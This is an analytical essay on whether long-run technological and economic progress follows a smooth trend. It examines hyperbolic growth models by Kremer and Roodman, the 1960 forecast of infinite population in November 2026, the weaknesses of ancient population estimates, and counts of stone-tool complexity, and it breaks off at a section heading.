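# Why technological progress may not follow a smooth trend: anomalies in the long-run record and what they mean for forecasting

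## What a smooth trend would be, and how progress is measured over millennia

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with the resources they have. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) treats technology broadly, as all the useful information that people pass on through culture, which includes double-entry bookkeeping as well as the tractor. Technology in this sense has grown enormously but very unevenly since the Stone Age. Some peoples kept the same tools for tens of thousands of years, some lost techniques their ancestors had used, and in the last three centuries output has grown faster than in any earlier period on record. Forecasters nevertheless tend to draw a smooth curve through the past and extend it.

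An anomaly is an observation far from what a stated trend predicts. Calling a century unusually slow therefore requires saying what pace we expected and how well we know the actual pace. Economists disagree about the expected pace, and for most of history they know the actual pace only roughly.

### Three curves

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, one curve of each kind starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 100.

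| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 190 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 200 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

Someone who had measured only the years 0 and 100 could not tell the curves apart. Fifty years later they differ considerably, and after two hundred they are much further apart.

In all of them, the growth rate equals s × y^B, where y is the size reached, s is a constant, and B, the scale effect, determines how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is linear when B is −1, exponential when B is zero, and hyperbolic when B is positive. The hyperbolic column uses B = 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next two take 50 and 25, and the total never exceeds 200. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term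 changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling takes a little over two-thirds as long as the last. A hyperbolic trend must eventually break because no real quantity becomes infinite, but it can still describe the past well up to the break.

A measurement of 2.8 in year 150 would match the exponential curve exactly but fall about 30% short of the hyperbolic one. Whether recent growth in world output looks fast or slow also depends on the curve chosen. In Roodman's data, gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, grew by about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3.4% a year from 1973 to 2019. A forecaster who had extended the exponential trend of 1870 to 1950, about 2% a year, would call the years after 1973 a boom. One who had started from the postwar pace and applied B = 0.55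 would have expected roughly 10% a year at the sizes the world economy actually reached, and would call the same years a slump.

Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like anomalies also depends on the trend they are compared with. Roodman plots GWP with both axes logarithmic and time counted back from 2050, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. On that plot, both revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" along the line. But the Industrial Revolution is the largest anomaly in the record when compared with an exponential fitted to the preceding millennia.

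### What there is to measure

Nobody can measure technology directly, so economists measure things it affects. Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total output, and income per person is that total divided by population. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. TFP is the usual measure for modern economies, but it requires statistics on workers and machines that do not exist for the distant past. Records of a single technology, such as the speed of the fastest vehicle, can be very exact but cover only that technology. For most of history, world population is the only quantity anyone can estimate on a global scale.

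The argument for using population as a proxy for technology goes back to Thomas Malthus. Suppose a village learns to get more grain from its fields. People eat better, and more of their children survive. More people then share the same land, so after some generations income per person falls back to near subsistence, but the village is still larger than before. An economy that works this way is called Malthusian.

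Output can be written as A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below one because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A × P^(α−1). If births and deaths hold income constant, A has to rise in proportion to P^(1−α). With α at one half, technology must have doubled if population has quadrupled. The economist Michael Kremer used this shortcut in an influential 1993 paper, where he usually held income fixed and so reduced a model of output and population to a model of population alone.

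The economic historian Brad DeLong gave the main evidence for the assumption in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998, in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint). A preindustrial population with plenty of food grows by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did, but world population grew by only about 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345 CE. DeLong infers that scarcity held growth down. Skeletons support this inference, since they show that adult men in preindustrial farming societies were about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches today or before farming.

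So flat income per person need not mean that nothing was happening. DeLong argued this again in 2025, against the economics columnist Steven Landsburg, who had written that "nothing happened" for some 99,800 years of human existence. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong multiplies average income by the square root of population, which amounts to the formula above with α at one half. This index rises more than sevenfold between 8000 BCE and 1500 CE. By his figures, it grew by 0.06% a year from 1000 BCE to 150 CE, by almost nothing from 150 to 800, by about 0.06% a year from 800 to 1500, and by at least 2.1% a year after 1870.

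DeLong is right that progress before steam looks flat partly because of how it is measured. But a sevenfold rise in his index over 9,500 years is about 0.02% a year, too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice, and the index depends heavily on the exponent applied to population. On Roodman's figures for 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE, income alone rises 1.6-fold, income multiplied by the square root of population rises sixteenfold, and income multiplied by population rises 171-fold. DeLong calls his growth rates "guesses" and says he would not insist on the square root.

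Population is also a misleading measure of technology when people die for reasons unrelated to it. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe but destroyed very little knowledge, and historians think the survivors' incomes rose. In Roodman's series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income and population move together, a flaw he acknowledges.

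### Where the ancient figures come from

Ancient China and Rome took censuses, and scholars have estimated how many people a given kind of farming could feed per square kilometre. Most of the rest of the population record is inferred. Economists most often use the figures in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which gives a population for every country at intervals of a century or half-century, in some cases from 400 BCE.

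Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones estimated the populations in their atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023). For Burma, the only quantitative evidence is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet the atlas gives populations from more than two thousand years earlier. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they gave numbers anyway. They sometimes worked backwards from the earliest census, but often they judged what kind of economy a country had and how many people it should have supported. They also assigned the same growth rate to places they thought were similar, so 35% of countries share a single rate for the years 1 to 1000.

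For anyone looking for anomalies, the practice that matters most is choosing world population totals to fit a smooth curve. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for 1 CE on the ground that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that, they said, everyone agrees describes population growth. A figure chosen for that reason cannot be evidence that population grew smoothly. This method may also hide real anomalies, because it would tend to smooth out a slump or surge in a poorly documented century.

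Other sources provide little check. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population seldom differ by more than 30%, but the estimators have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. Guinnane adds that McEvedy and Jones's totals agree with earlier ones largely because they constructed them to agree. Angus Maddison, whose work supplies most historical figures for output and income, used the atlas extensively for the years before 1500. Where later research allowed, he revised it, changing 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, and he doubled Peru's population in the year 1000. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins Maddison's figures to the World Bank's in a single line from 1 CE to the present, which makes the early figures look much more reliable than they are.

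Kremer's series reaches further back, but on very thin evidence. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used three numbers from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey: 125,000 people a million years ago, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.3 million in 25,000 BCE. Hanson (2000), an economist who models growth as a sequence of exponential eras, dismissed them as "forty year old speculations" and substituted newer estimates. Roodman then checked one of the replacements, found an apparent arithmetic error, and went back to Deevey's numbers. The replacement's author had printed half a million people, but multiplying his figures for area and density gives 9.65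 million.

Estimating world output requires estimates of income as well as population. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background review for the book *What We Owe the Future*, names only two long-run estimates of world output that come close to good practice, Maddison's and DeLong's. Only DeLong's goes back to one million BCE. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when world income was higher, with each extra percentage point of annual population growth associated with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relation held in earlier times and used it to estimate income in each period from Kremer's population growth figures. He acknowledged that economists without data can "make data up out of thin air" by such inference. His preferred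 series also multiplies growth since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that did not exist in 1800.

Roodman objects that DeLong took his slope from the period when the world was leaving the Malthusian condition and applied it to the period when that condition held. He also objects that DeLong averaged population growth over neighbouring intervals without weighting them by length, so for the year 1 CE the thirteen years from 1 to 14 count as much as the two centuries before.

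Maddison's and DeLong's income series differ on whether the average person got richer or poorer over the first millennium, which includes the height and the fall of Rome. In Maddison's 2010 figures, income per person falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. By DeLong's method, it rises from $404 to $494 by 1000, and then only to $512 by 1500. With the same population figures, world output over the first millennium grows by about half using Maddison's incomes and nearly doubles using DeLong's. Maddison's numbers are the better guide to this period, since they at least draw on evidence about particular regions, but they are too rough for a 3% fall to be evidence of decline.

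Before 1500, the output series mostly reflect population. Roodman's table combines Maddison's incomes with a constant $400 per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier. In it, population accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in gross world product between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, measured in logarithms. Errors in the population estimates therefore carry over almost fully into the output estimates.

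HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on, gives error ranges for its estimates: plus or minus 100% at 10,000 BCE, 75% at 1 CE, 25% in 1700, 5% in 1900 and 1% in 2000. Its compilers do not say how confident they are that the true values fall within these ranges. Roodman uses the ranges to give the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. That is sensible, but it treats the errors as random noise around the true values, and Guinnane's findings suggest that many of the errors make the record look smoother than it should.

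### One number at 1 CE

Errors of this size can change whether growth appears to have sped up. DeLong, following Kremer, puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up, as a hyperbolic trend requires. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the middle figure would be enough to overturn this result.

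| People in 1 CE | Growth per year before 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the population in 1 CE was 255 million, 50% higher, growth slowed instead of accelerating. If it was 231 million, the growth rate was constant and population followed a simple exponential for 12,000 years. Roodman's table has slightly different figures, 168 million for 1 CE and 438 million for 1500, which raise the 1 CE population that gives constant growth to about 237 million. HYDE's margin of error of 75% around 168 million runs from 42 to 294 million, which includes all of these values.

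The middle figure has this effect because it is used to calculate both growth rates. An estimate that is too low makes the growth before it look too slow and the growth after it look too fast, creating a false acceleration. An estimate that is too high does the reverse. This problem affects any test of whether growth rises with size, and more elaborate statistics do not remove it.

Larger differences in growth rates are much more reliable. Population grew by about 0.8% a year between 1700 and 2010, and by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Even if the 1700 figure is raised by HYDE's full 25% and the figure for 10,000 BCE is halved, the modern rate is still about fourteen times the earlier one. We can therefore be about as certain that growth sped up enormously in the modern era as we can be of anything in economic history. We cannot tell from the population totals before 1500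 whether growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as on a hyperbolic curve, or jumped from one steady rate to another.

### The futures at stake

The shape of past progress matters to forecasters because extrapolating different shapes leads to different kinds of future. Bostrom sorts the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, a condition radically changed by technology or wealth. He thinks endless collapse and recovery unlikely, since it would need a mechanism strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to cause extinction. He finds a permanent halt near today's level implausible because it would break several long trends at once. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, divide possible futures into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation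 and expansion into space. They concede that "status quo" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the state of civilisation stays the same, that its trend continues, or that the trend keeps changing as it has been changing. A forecaster who expects the status quo to continue could therefore mean a standstill, steady growth or explosive growth.

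## World population and the forecast of infinity for November 2026

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated the date in *Doomsday* by fitting a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and extrapolating it. The choice of a Friday the 13th was presumably a joke, but the curve fitted the data very well. The forecast is also an unusually clean test of a hyperbolic trend, because it was made more than sixty years ago and demographers have measured population fairly well since 1950.

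### The equation and its record

Biologists usually assume that a growing animal population slows down as its members compete for food, until it levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot make agreements play against one another, but people form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species plays as one player against nature. A larger coalition might play better. So they let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which gives

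N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where N is population, t is the date, t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. They collected 24 estimates of world population and threw out those that seemed to be copies of others. Least squares gave t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The fraction 0.87 of a year is what puts the date in mid-November. The scale effect B is 1/k, or 1.01. Since k is so close to one, the formula says roughly that population equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling uses up half of the time that remains.

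The population estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 that Deevey proposed in the same year.

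A 7% deviation is suspiciously small. HYDE's margin of error for population in 1 CE is ten times as large, so some of the closeness must come from the estimators agreeing with one another. Even with outright copies removed, the estimates still share assumptions about how population ought to have grown.

The figures since 1958 do not have this problem. The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the population figures Roodman compiled for the years to 2019 and the United Nations' 2024 estimate for 2025.

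| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Von Foerster and colleagues left 1958 out of their fit, so even the first row is a small test of the formula, which came out 8% too low. It stayed too low until around 1993, because the postwar population grew faster than the hyperbola. After that the formula rose far above the actual population, giving 96 billion for the start of 2025 and about 1.4 trillion for the start of October 2026. Delaying the date of infinity by the full 5.5 years would still give about 25 billion for 2025, which is far too high.

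The growth rate of world population had peaked more than twenty years before 1990, but the forecast for that year was still within 5% of the actual total. Someone who compared only the totals might have called the forecast a success. By then the formula required population to grow by 2.7% a year, and it was actually growing by about 1.7%. Because a total includes all the growth of earlier decades, it can stay close to a trend long after the process behind the trend has changed.

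### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered an analogy from game theory but no economics. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism in the form of a feedback loop.

If one person in a million thinks of something useful each year, four million people produce four ideas a year and four hundred million produce four hundred. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, and one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it too. Economists call such a good nonrival. So the larger population improves its technology faster, and everyone can share the improvement. Better technology yields more food. In a Malthusian economy, more food leads to a larger population, which produces still more ideas.

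In the previous section's formula for output, A × P^α, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology when income per person is fixed. With α at two-thirds, a technique that makes land and labour 1% more productive eventually supports about 3% more people. Kremer then adds the assumption about ideas, that technology grows at a rate g × P, where g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two together gives

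growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

This is a hyperbola with B equal to one, which is almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found by curve-fitting.

The argument depends on the number of people in contact with one another, so it does not imply that countries with more people should grow faster. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use techniques invented by at least as many. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other, including Tasmania.

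Kremer tested the loop on world population using 37 observations, beginning one million years ago. He regressed the growth rate between each observation and the next on the population at the start of the interval. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would be zero and population would have grown exponentially. The slope was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The intercept was close to zero, as the model requires. Using only the years after 200 BCE gave a similar slope, 0.537. In a set of 11 evenly spaced observations, the slope was 1.11, about twice as large, so we can be much more confident that it is positive than about its size.

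Most of this result comes from twentieth-century data. Before 1850 world population was always below 1.2 billion and growth was always below 0.6% a year, so those observations cluster in one corner of the graph, and the modern ones, far away on both axes, largely determine the slope. Errors in the prehistoric figures therefore have fairly little effect on the regression, but it also provides little evidence about whether growth was already speeding up before 1700.

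Kremer thought that errors in the data would, if anything, weaken his result. A population figure that is too low exaggerates the growth after it, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he was trying to show. He worried more that historians had a theory in mind when they chose their numbers, but he reasoned that anyone who filled gaps with an exponential curve would have biased the data towards constant growth. By that reasoning, Guinnane's discovery that McEvedy and Jones liked totals that suited an "exponentially rising curve" would strengthen Kremer's case, but only if they meant "exponentially" in the strict sense. People often use the word for any curve that bends upward.

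Kremer offers evidence against one simple alternative to population as the cause of the acceleration, the idea that each technological advance speeds up the next whether or not there are more people. To reproduce the population record this way with α at two-thirds, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level, so doubling technology would make it grow eight times as fast. By his reckoning, technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold. This rules out the simple alternative, but not explanations in which institutions or education changed along the way.

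The value of B depends on assumptions about inventors. In Kremer's simple version, each person adds a constant percentage to the stock of technology. If each person instead adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as the stock grows, B falls from one to α, or about two-thirds. When Kremer estimated B from data, he got values around one. Roodman quotes one estimate of 1.03 and another of 1.22 (standard error 0.11), the latter from a series that stops in 1960.

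### The fertility decline

According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's straight line implies growth of about 4% a year at the 2019 population of 7.6 billion, but actual growth was 1.1%.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they died faster. According to United Nations estimates that Roodman cites, the average woman had 4.97 births at the rates of 1950–55 and 2.47 at those of 2015–20. This broke the link in Kremer's loop between more food and more people, which Kremer explained with an extension of the same model.

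Kremer's simple version lets population adjust at once to any improvement in technology, but there is a limit to how fast people can multiply. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income per person hardly rises. As population grows, technology improves faster, until population can no longer keep up and income per person has to rise. Kremer assumes that a little extra income leads people to have larger surviving families and that a lot of it leads them to have smaller ones, so population growth falls once income is high enough. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income when they spend time raising children, and parents also spend more on schooling each child.

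On Kremer's account, the acceleration brought about its own end, without famine or a shortage of space. This fits what happened, but he wrote it a quarter of a century after the peak. His model implies that income must start to rise. He added the turn from larger to smaller families as parents grow richer because fertility surveys had already found it. Von Foerster and colleagues would have needed that observation in 1960 to predict the end of the acceleration.

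The 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" said that a control mechanism, which it called a "peoplo-stat", would have to cut the average family to a little above two children, and that setting one up would be extraordinarily difficult. Within sixty years the world had come most of the way to that figure, mainly because parents chose to have fewer children, although some governments, above all China's, imposed limits.

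The United Nations does not expect the acceleration to return. Its 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. Even in the high variant of its 2019 projections, which assumes larger families, growth slows to 0.7% a year by 2100. Projections that far ahead depend on guesses about how many children people not yet born will want, so the height and date of the peak are quite uncertain. But for population to follow the hyperbola, the growth rate would have to stop falling and rise steeply, and it does not do so in any variant that Roodman cites.

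### Roodman's model of world output

Technological progress could keep accelerating even though population growth no longer does. Families stopped having more children as output rose, but societies still invest part of the extra output in machines, schooling and research. If new ideas now depend on research spending as well as population, total output may be a better measure than population of how fast a society can innovate. Roodman chose gross world product for this reason. He wrote his paper in 2020 but did not post it as a preprint until May 2026, and its data end in 2019.

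He uses a small example to show why higher output can make growth speed up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. Investing the same share of output now adds four units to each input instead of one, so each goes from two to six. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

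Roodman's equation for the whole record is, informally,

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output. The first term is the familiar hyperbola. The second, δ, is a constant rate at which productive capacity wears away or is forgotten. The shocks stand for plagues, wars, lucky inventions and the like, and they arrive continuously, so that an early one affects everything after it. If an epidemic delays the wheel by a thousand years, it also delays whatever people would have built with wheels. When Roodman simulated histories from the fitted equation, starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, one took off by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

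Kremer and earlier authors fitted a smooth curve and added a separate error to each observation. This method suits the data poorly because one gap between observations is 5,000 years and another is ten, and shocks have far more time to accumulate over the longer gap. Roodman tested this method and his own on simulated histories whose true B he knew. The older method's estimates of B scattered nearly three times as widely as his.

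His preferred fit begins in 10,000 BCE, uses one observation per decade after 1950, and gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the simulations that start from actual output in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. His 95% range for that median is 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity avoidable.

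A simpler calculation shows where such dates come from. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, because 2^−0.55 is about 0.68. The next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6. The endless series adds up to about 41 years, so output would reach infinity in 2060.

Roodman's median comes 13 years earlier because his equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, regardless of how fast it has grown recently. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, his fitted values give growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. The forecast of 2047 therefore assumes that growth more than doubles at once, before any further acceleration.

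The date also depends on which observations go into the fit.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
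| Population since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |

Using annual data moves the date by about two decades or more. Roodman prefers one observation per decade because booms and recessions, which soon reverse, lower the estimate of B in annual data. That is a fair reason, but his choice cuts the sample from 97 observations to 35 by thinning out the years since 1950, which include most of the slow growth that counts against a hyperbola.

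Errors in the ancient figures matter less for the date. When Roodman lowered every observation by an amount that grew with its age, then raised them all in the same way, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test covers errors that all run in one direction, but it does not show how much one wrong figure in the middle of the series, such as the population in 1 CE, would change the date.

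When Roodman stops his data in 2000, the median year of infinity is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047, 16 years later. With DeLong's estimates of output instead of Roodman's, also ending in 2000, the median is 2022.

The population-only fit fails differently from the 1960 forecast. At the 2019 population, the fitted curve gives growth of about 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%. But the curve's growth rate rises from there, while the actual rate has been falling for half a century. The equation can represent the fertility decline only as a long run of negative random shocks, after which the old acceleration resumes. The fit therefore still predicts an infinite population, but delays it to 2175. Roodman considers the equation less suitable for population than for output because it omits income, which changed how many children people wanted.

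### Where the curve misses

A hyperbola describes the last 12,000 years better than a single exponential does, and Roodman's statistical test rejects constant growth with a p-value below 0.001. This is weak evidence for a hyperbola in particular, because the modern growth rate is so much higher than the ancient one that almost any accelerating curve would fit better than a single exponential, including Hanson's sequence of exponential eras.

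Roodman therefore also tested whether his own equation was adequate. For each date, he used it to simulate many paths from the previous observation and noted where the real figure ranked among them. If the equation were right, the ranks would be spread evenly from lowest to highest, and one rank would not help predict the next.

In the preferred fit the figures are spread evenly enough to pass (p = 0.49), although he warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. They fail the second requirement (p = 0.007) because high values follow high ones and low values low ones. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 climb steadily within the predicted range, and those since 1960 fall steadily. The two fits with annual data fail both tests.

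That check used an equation fitted to the whole record, including the observations being tested. Roodman also ran a stricter test, fitting the equation only to the data before each date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the fast growth leading up to each date. The four most recent observations, from 1990 on, were all at low percentiles. Growth was therefore well above the hyperbola early in the industrial era and well below it later, and the overall fit is good partly because these two errors offset each other.

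The fertility decline explains some of the second miss, but not most of it. By Roodman's figures, annual growth in world output slowed by about 1.5 percentage points between 1950–73 and 1973–2019. Population growth slowed by about half a point, which accounts for roughly a third of the slowdown, and slower growth of income per person accounts for the rest. Population explains a smaller share of the gap between actual growth and the hyperbola. If population had grown in 2019 at its 1968 peak rate and incomes had risen as fast as they did, output would have grown by about 4%, while the equation requires 7%. The fertility decline may also account for some of the missing growth indirectly, since fewer births eventually mean fewer researchers.

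The equation also fits the early part of the record badly. When Roodman fits it to the full million years, it implies a 98% chance that our earliest ancestors would never have reached sustained growth. Of 99 simulated histories, one reaches it and the other 98 decay. We might have been lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to do the calculation. It seems more likely that one fixed set of parameters cannot describe both a million years of near-standstill and the few thousand years after it. Roodman suspects the arrival of language changed how ideas spread, which is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

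### What to make of a forecast of infinity

The obvious objection is that world output cannot become infinite, so a model that implies it must be false. Robert Solow, whose growth theory economists have taught since the 1950s, joked that any growing quantity may eventually exceed every limit, but that claiming it will do so "before Christmas" is another matter.

Roodman accepts that infinity will not happen but does not think this refutes the model. He argues that Solow's theory avoids infinity only because it assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Once output can affect every input, steady growth becomes unstable, and the slightest disturbance ends it. In Roodman's models, the economy then either decays or grows faster and faster. Under assumptions he finds plausible, growth usually accelerates, even if each invention makes the next one harder. In his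 view, economists have a simple explanation for accelerating growth but no equally simple one for the nearly constant growth of income in rich countries over the last two centuries.

He reads the infinity as a sign that the equation is being applied outside the range in which it works, and that some factor it omits must become important before the date arrives. The equation assumes that new ideas spread instantly, but people take years to adopt them. It also assumes that people invest a fixed share of output, though they would surely change that share in an economy that was exploding or collapsing. And it omits the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

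To see what a physical limit might do, he added natural resources to a simulated economy. The resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year, and production depletes them. At first they slowly build up, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner than it would without this build-up. Then the growing economy uses resources faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody in the simulation can switch to another source of energy or decide to slow down. But the run shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years without approaching infinity, so the impossibility of infinite output is not enough reason to reject all models of accelerating growth.

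Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks it might grow explosively again, most likely because of artificial intelligence, or it might collapse.

This is a reasonable defence of the hyperbola as a description of the past, but it makes the hyperbola much weaker as a forecast. If something must intervene before the date, and the equation contains no information about what or when, then 2047 is only a year by which the equation will have failed. "Explosion or collapse or something in between" is also very hard to refute. Steady growth of 2 or 3% a year for the rest of the century would count against it, but Roodman allows that the recent steadiness may be a pause, and further steady growth could always be explained as a longer pause.

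The hyperbola's failed finite predictions are a stronger objection to it than the impossibility of infinity. It predicted a population of 23 billion and output growth of 7% for 2019. Exponential growth also becomes physically impossible if it goes on long enough, yet economists use it every day. In the one case where we know how growth departed from the curve, population growth stopped accelerating 58 years before the predicted date of infinity, when there were 3.5 billion people, because parents wanted smaller families.

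## Stone tools and the late start of farming

Toolmakers worked stone in much the same way for more than a million years. Our own species lived without farming for most of its history, and then people in several regions took it up independently within a few thousand years of one another.

No single exponential trend can span such a long delay. World population grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the 12,000 years before industry. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) extrapolated that rate backwards from the billion people alive in 1800 and arrived at a few individuals about 50,000 years ago. A hyperbola allows for much slower early growth. Under the formula of von Foerster and colleagues, population only tripled between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago. In Kremer's model, with α at two-thirds, population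 can triple with only a 44% improvement in technology. Thus 1.2 million years of barely visible progress would be consistent with a hyperbolic trend, though a sudden leap at the end of that period might be an anomaly.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the dates of later stone technologies. From about 2.9 million years ago, toolmakers struck sharp flakes from a hand-held core, a technology called the Oldowan. From about 1.75 million years ago, they also made hand-axes flaked on both faces.

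*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) examines when toolmakers began to rely on cumulative culture, in which people learn improvements from one another and add to them over generations until the result is beyond what anyone could invent alone. Paige and Perreault ranked 62 ways of making a stone tool, from 57 sites, by their number of steps, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. For example, trimming the edge of a core before striking off a flake takes more steps than striking alone.

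For comparison, the researchers used chimpanzees' stone tools, attempts by people with no stoneworking experience, and random flaking. None of these requires knowledge from earlier generations. IFLScience's *When did our ancient ancestors start to build on the knowledge* reported that they took between one and six steps.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline (apes, novices, random flaking) | 1–6 |
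| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

For 2.7 million years, toolmakers hardly went beyond the baseline. Scientific American reports that by about 300,000 years ago, their technology was twice as complex as chimpanzees' nut-cracking tools. Paige and Perreault infer that cumulative culture began near 600,000 years ago, possibly before Neanderthals and modern humans separated. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) cites hearths and wooden structures from the same broad period as supporting evidence. The builders of these structures cut the logs with stone blades on handles.

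The counts show that the maximum number of steps rose, but not precisely when. The 62 sequences span 3.3 million years, an average of one every 53,000 years. The last row of the table also includes tools from Greenland, Oceania and the Americas, which people reached only late in that period, so the 18-step maximum may be much younger than 600,000 years. Younger sites also generally survive in larger numbers, and a larger sample tends to have a higher maximum even when toolmaking has not changed. The minimum rose only from four steps to five, so people kept making simple tools alongside the complicated ones.

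A count of steps also doesn't show how well people carried them out. Key describes highly capable, controlled flaking at Lokalalei 2C in Kenya at least 2.27 million years ago, in the period when toolmaking took two to four steps. Better technology is also not always more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution*, a critique of the idea that technology keeps getting more complex, objects that two studies often cited for this idea counted scientific contributions and traced inventions back to earlier ones, but neither measured complexity. Research teams also classify tools differently. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, on hand-axes and cores from Jaljulia in Israel, warns that some apparent differences between sites may reflect what each team counts as "prepared cores".

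### How one find can move the curve

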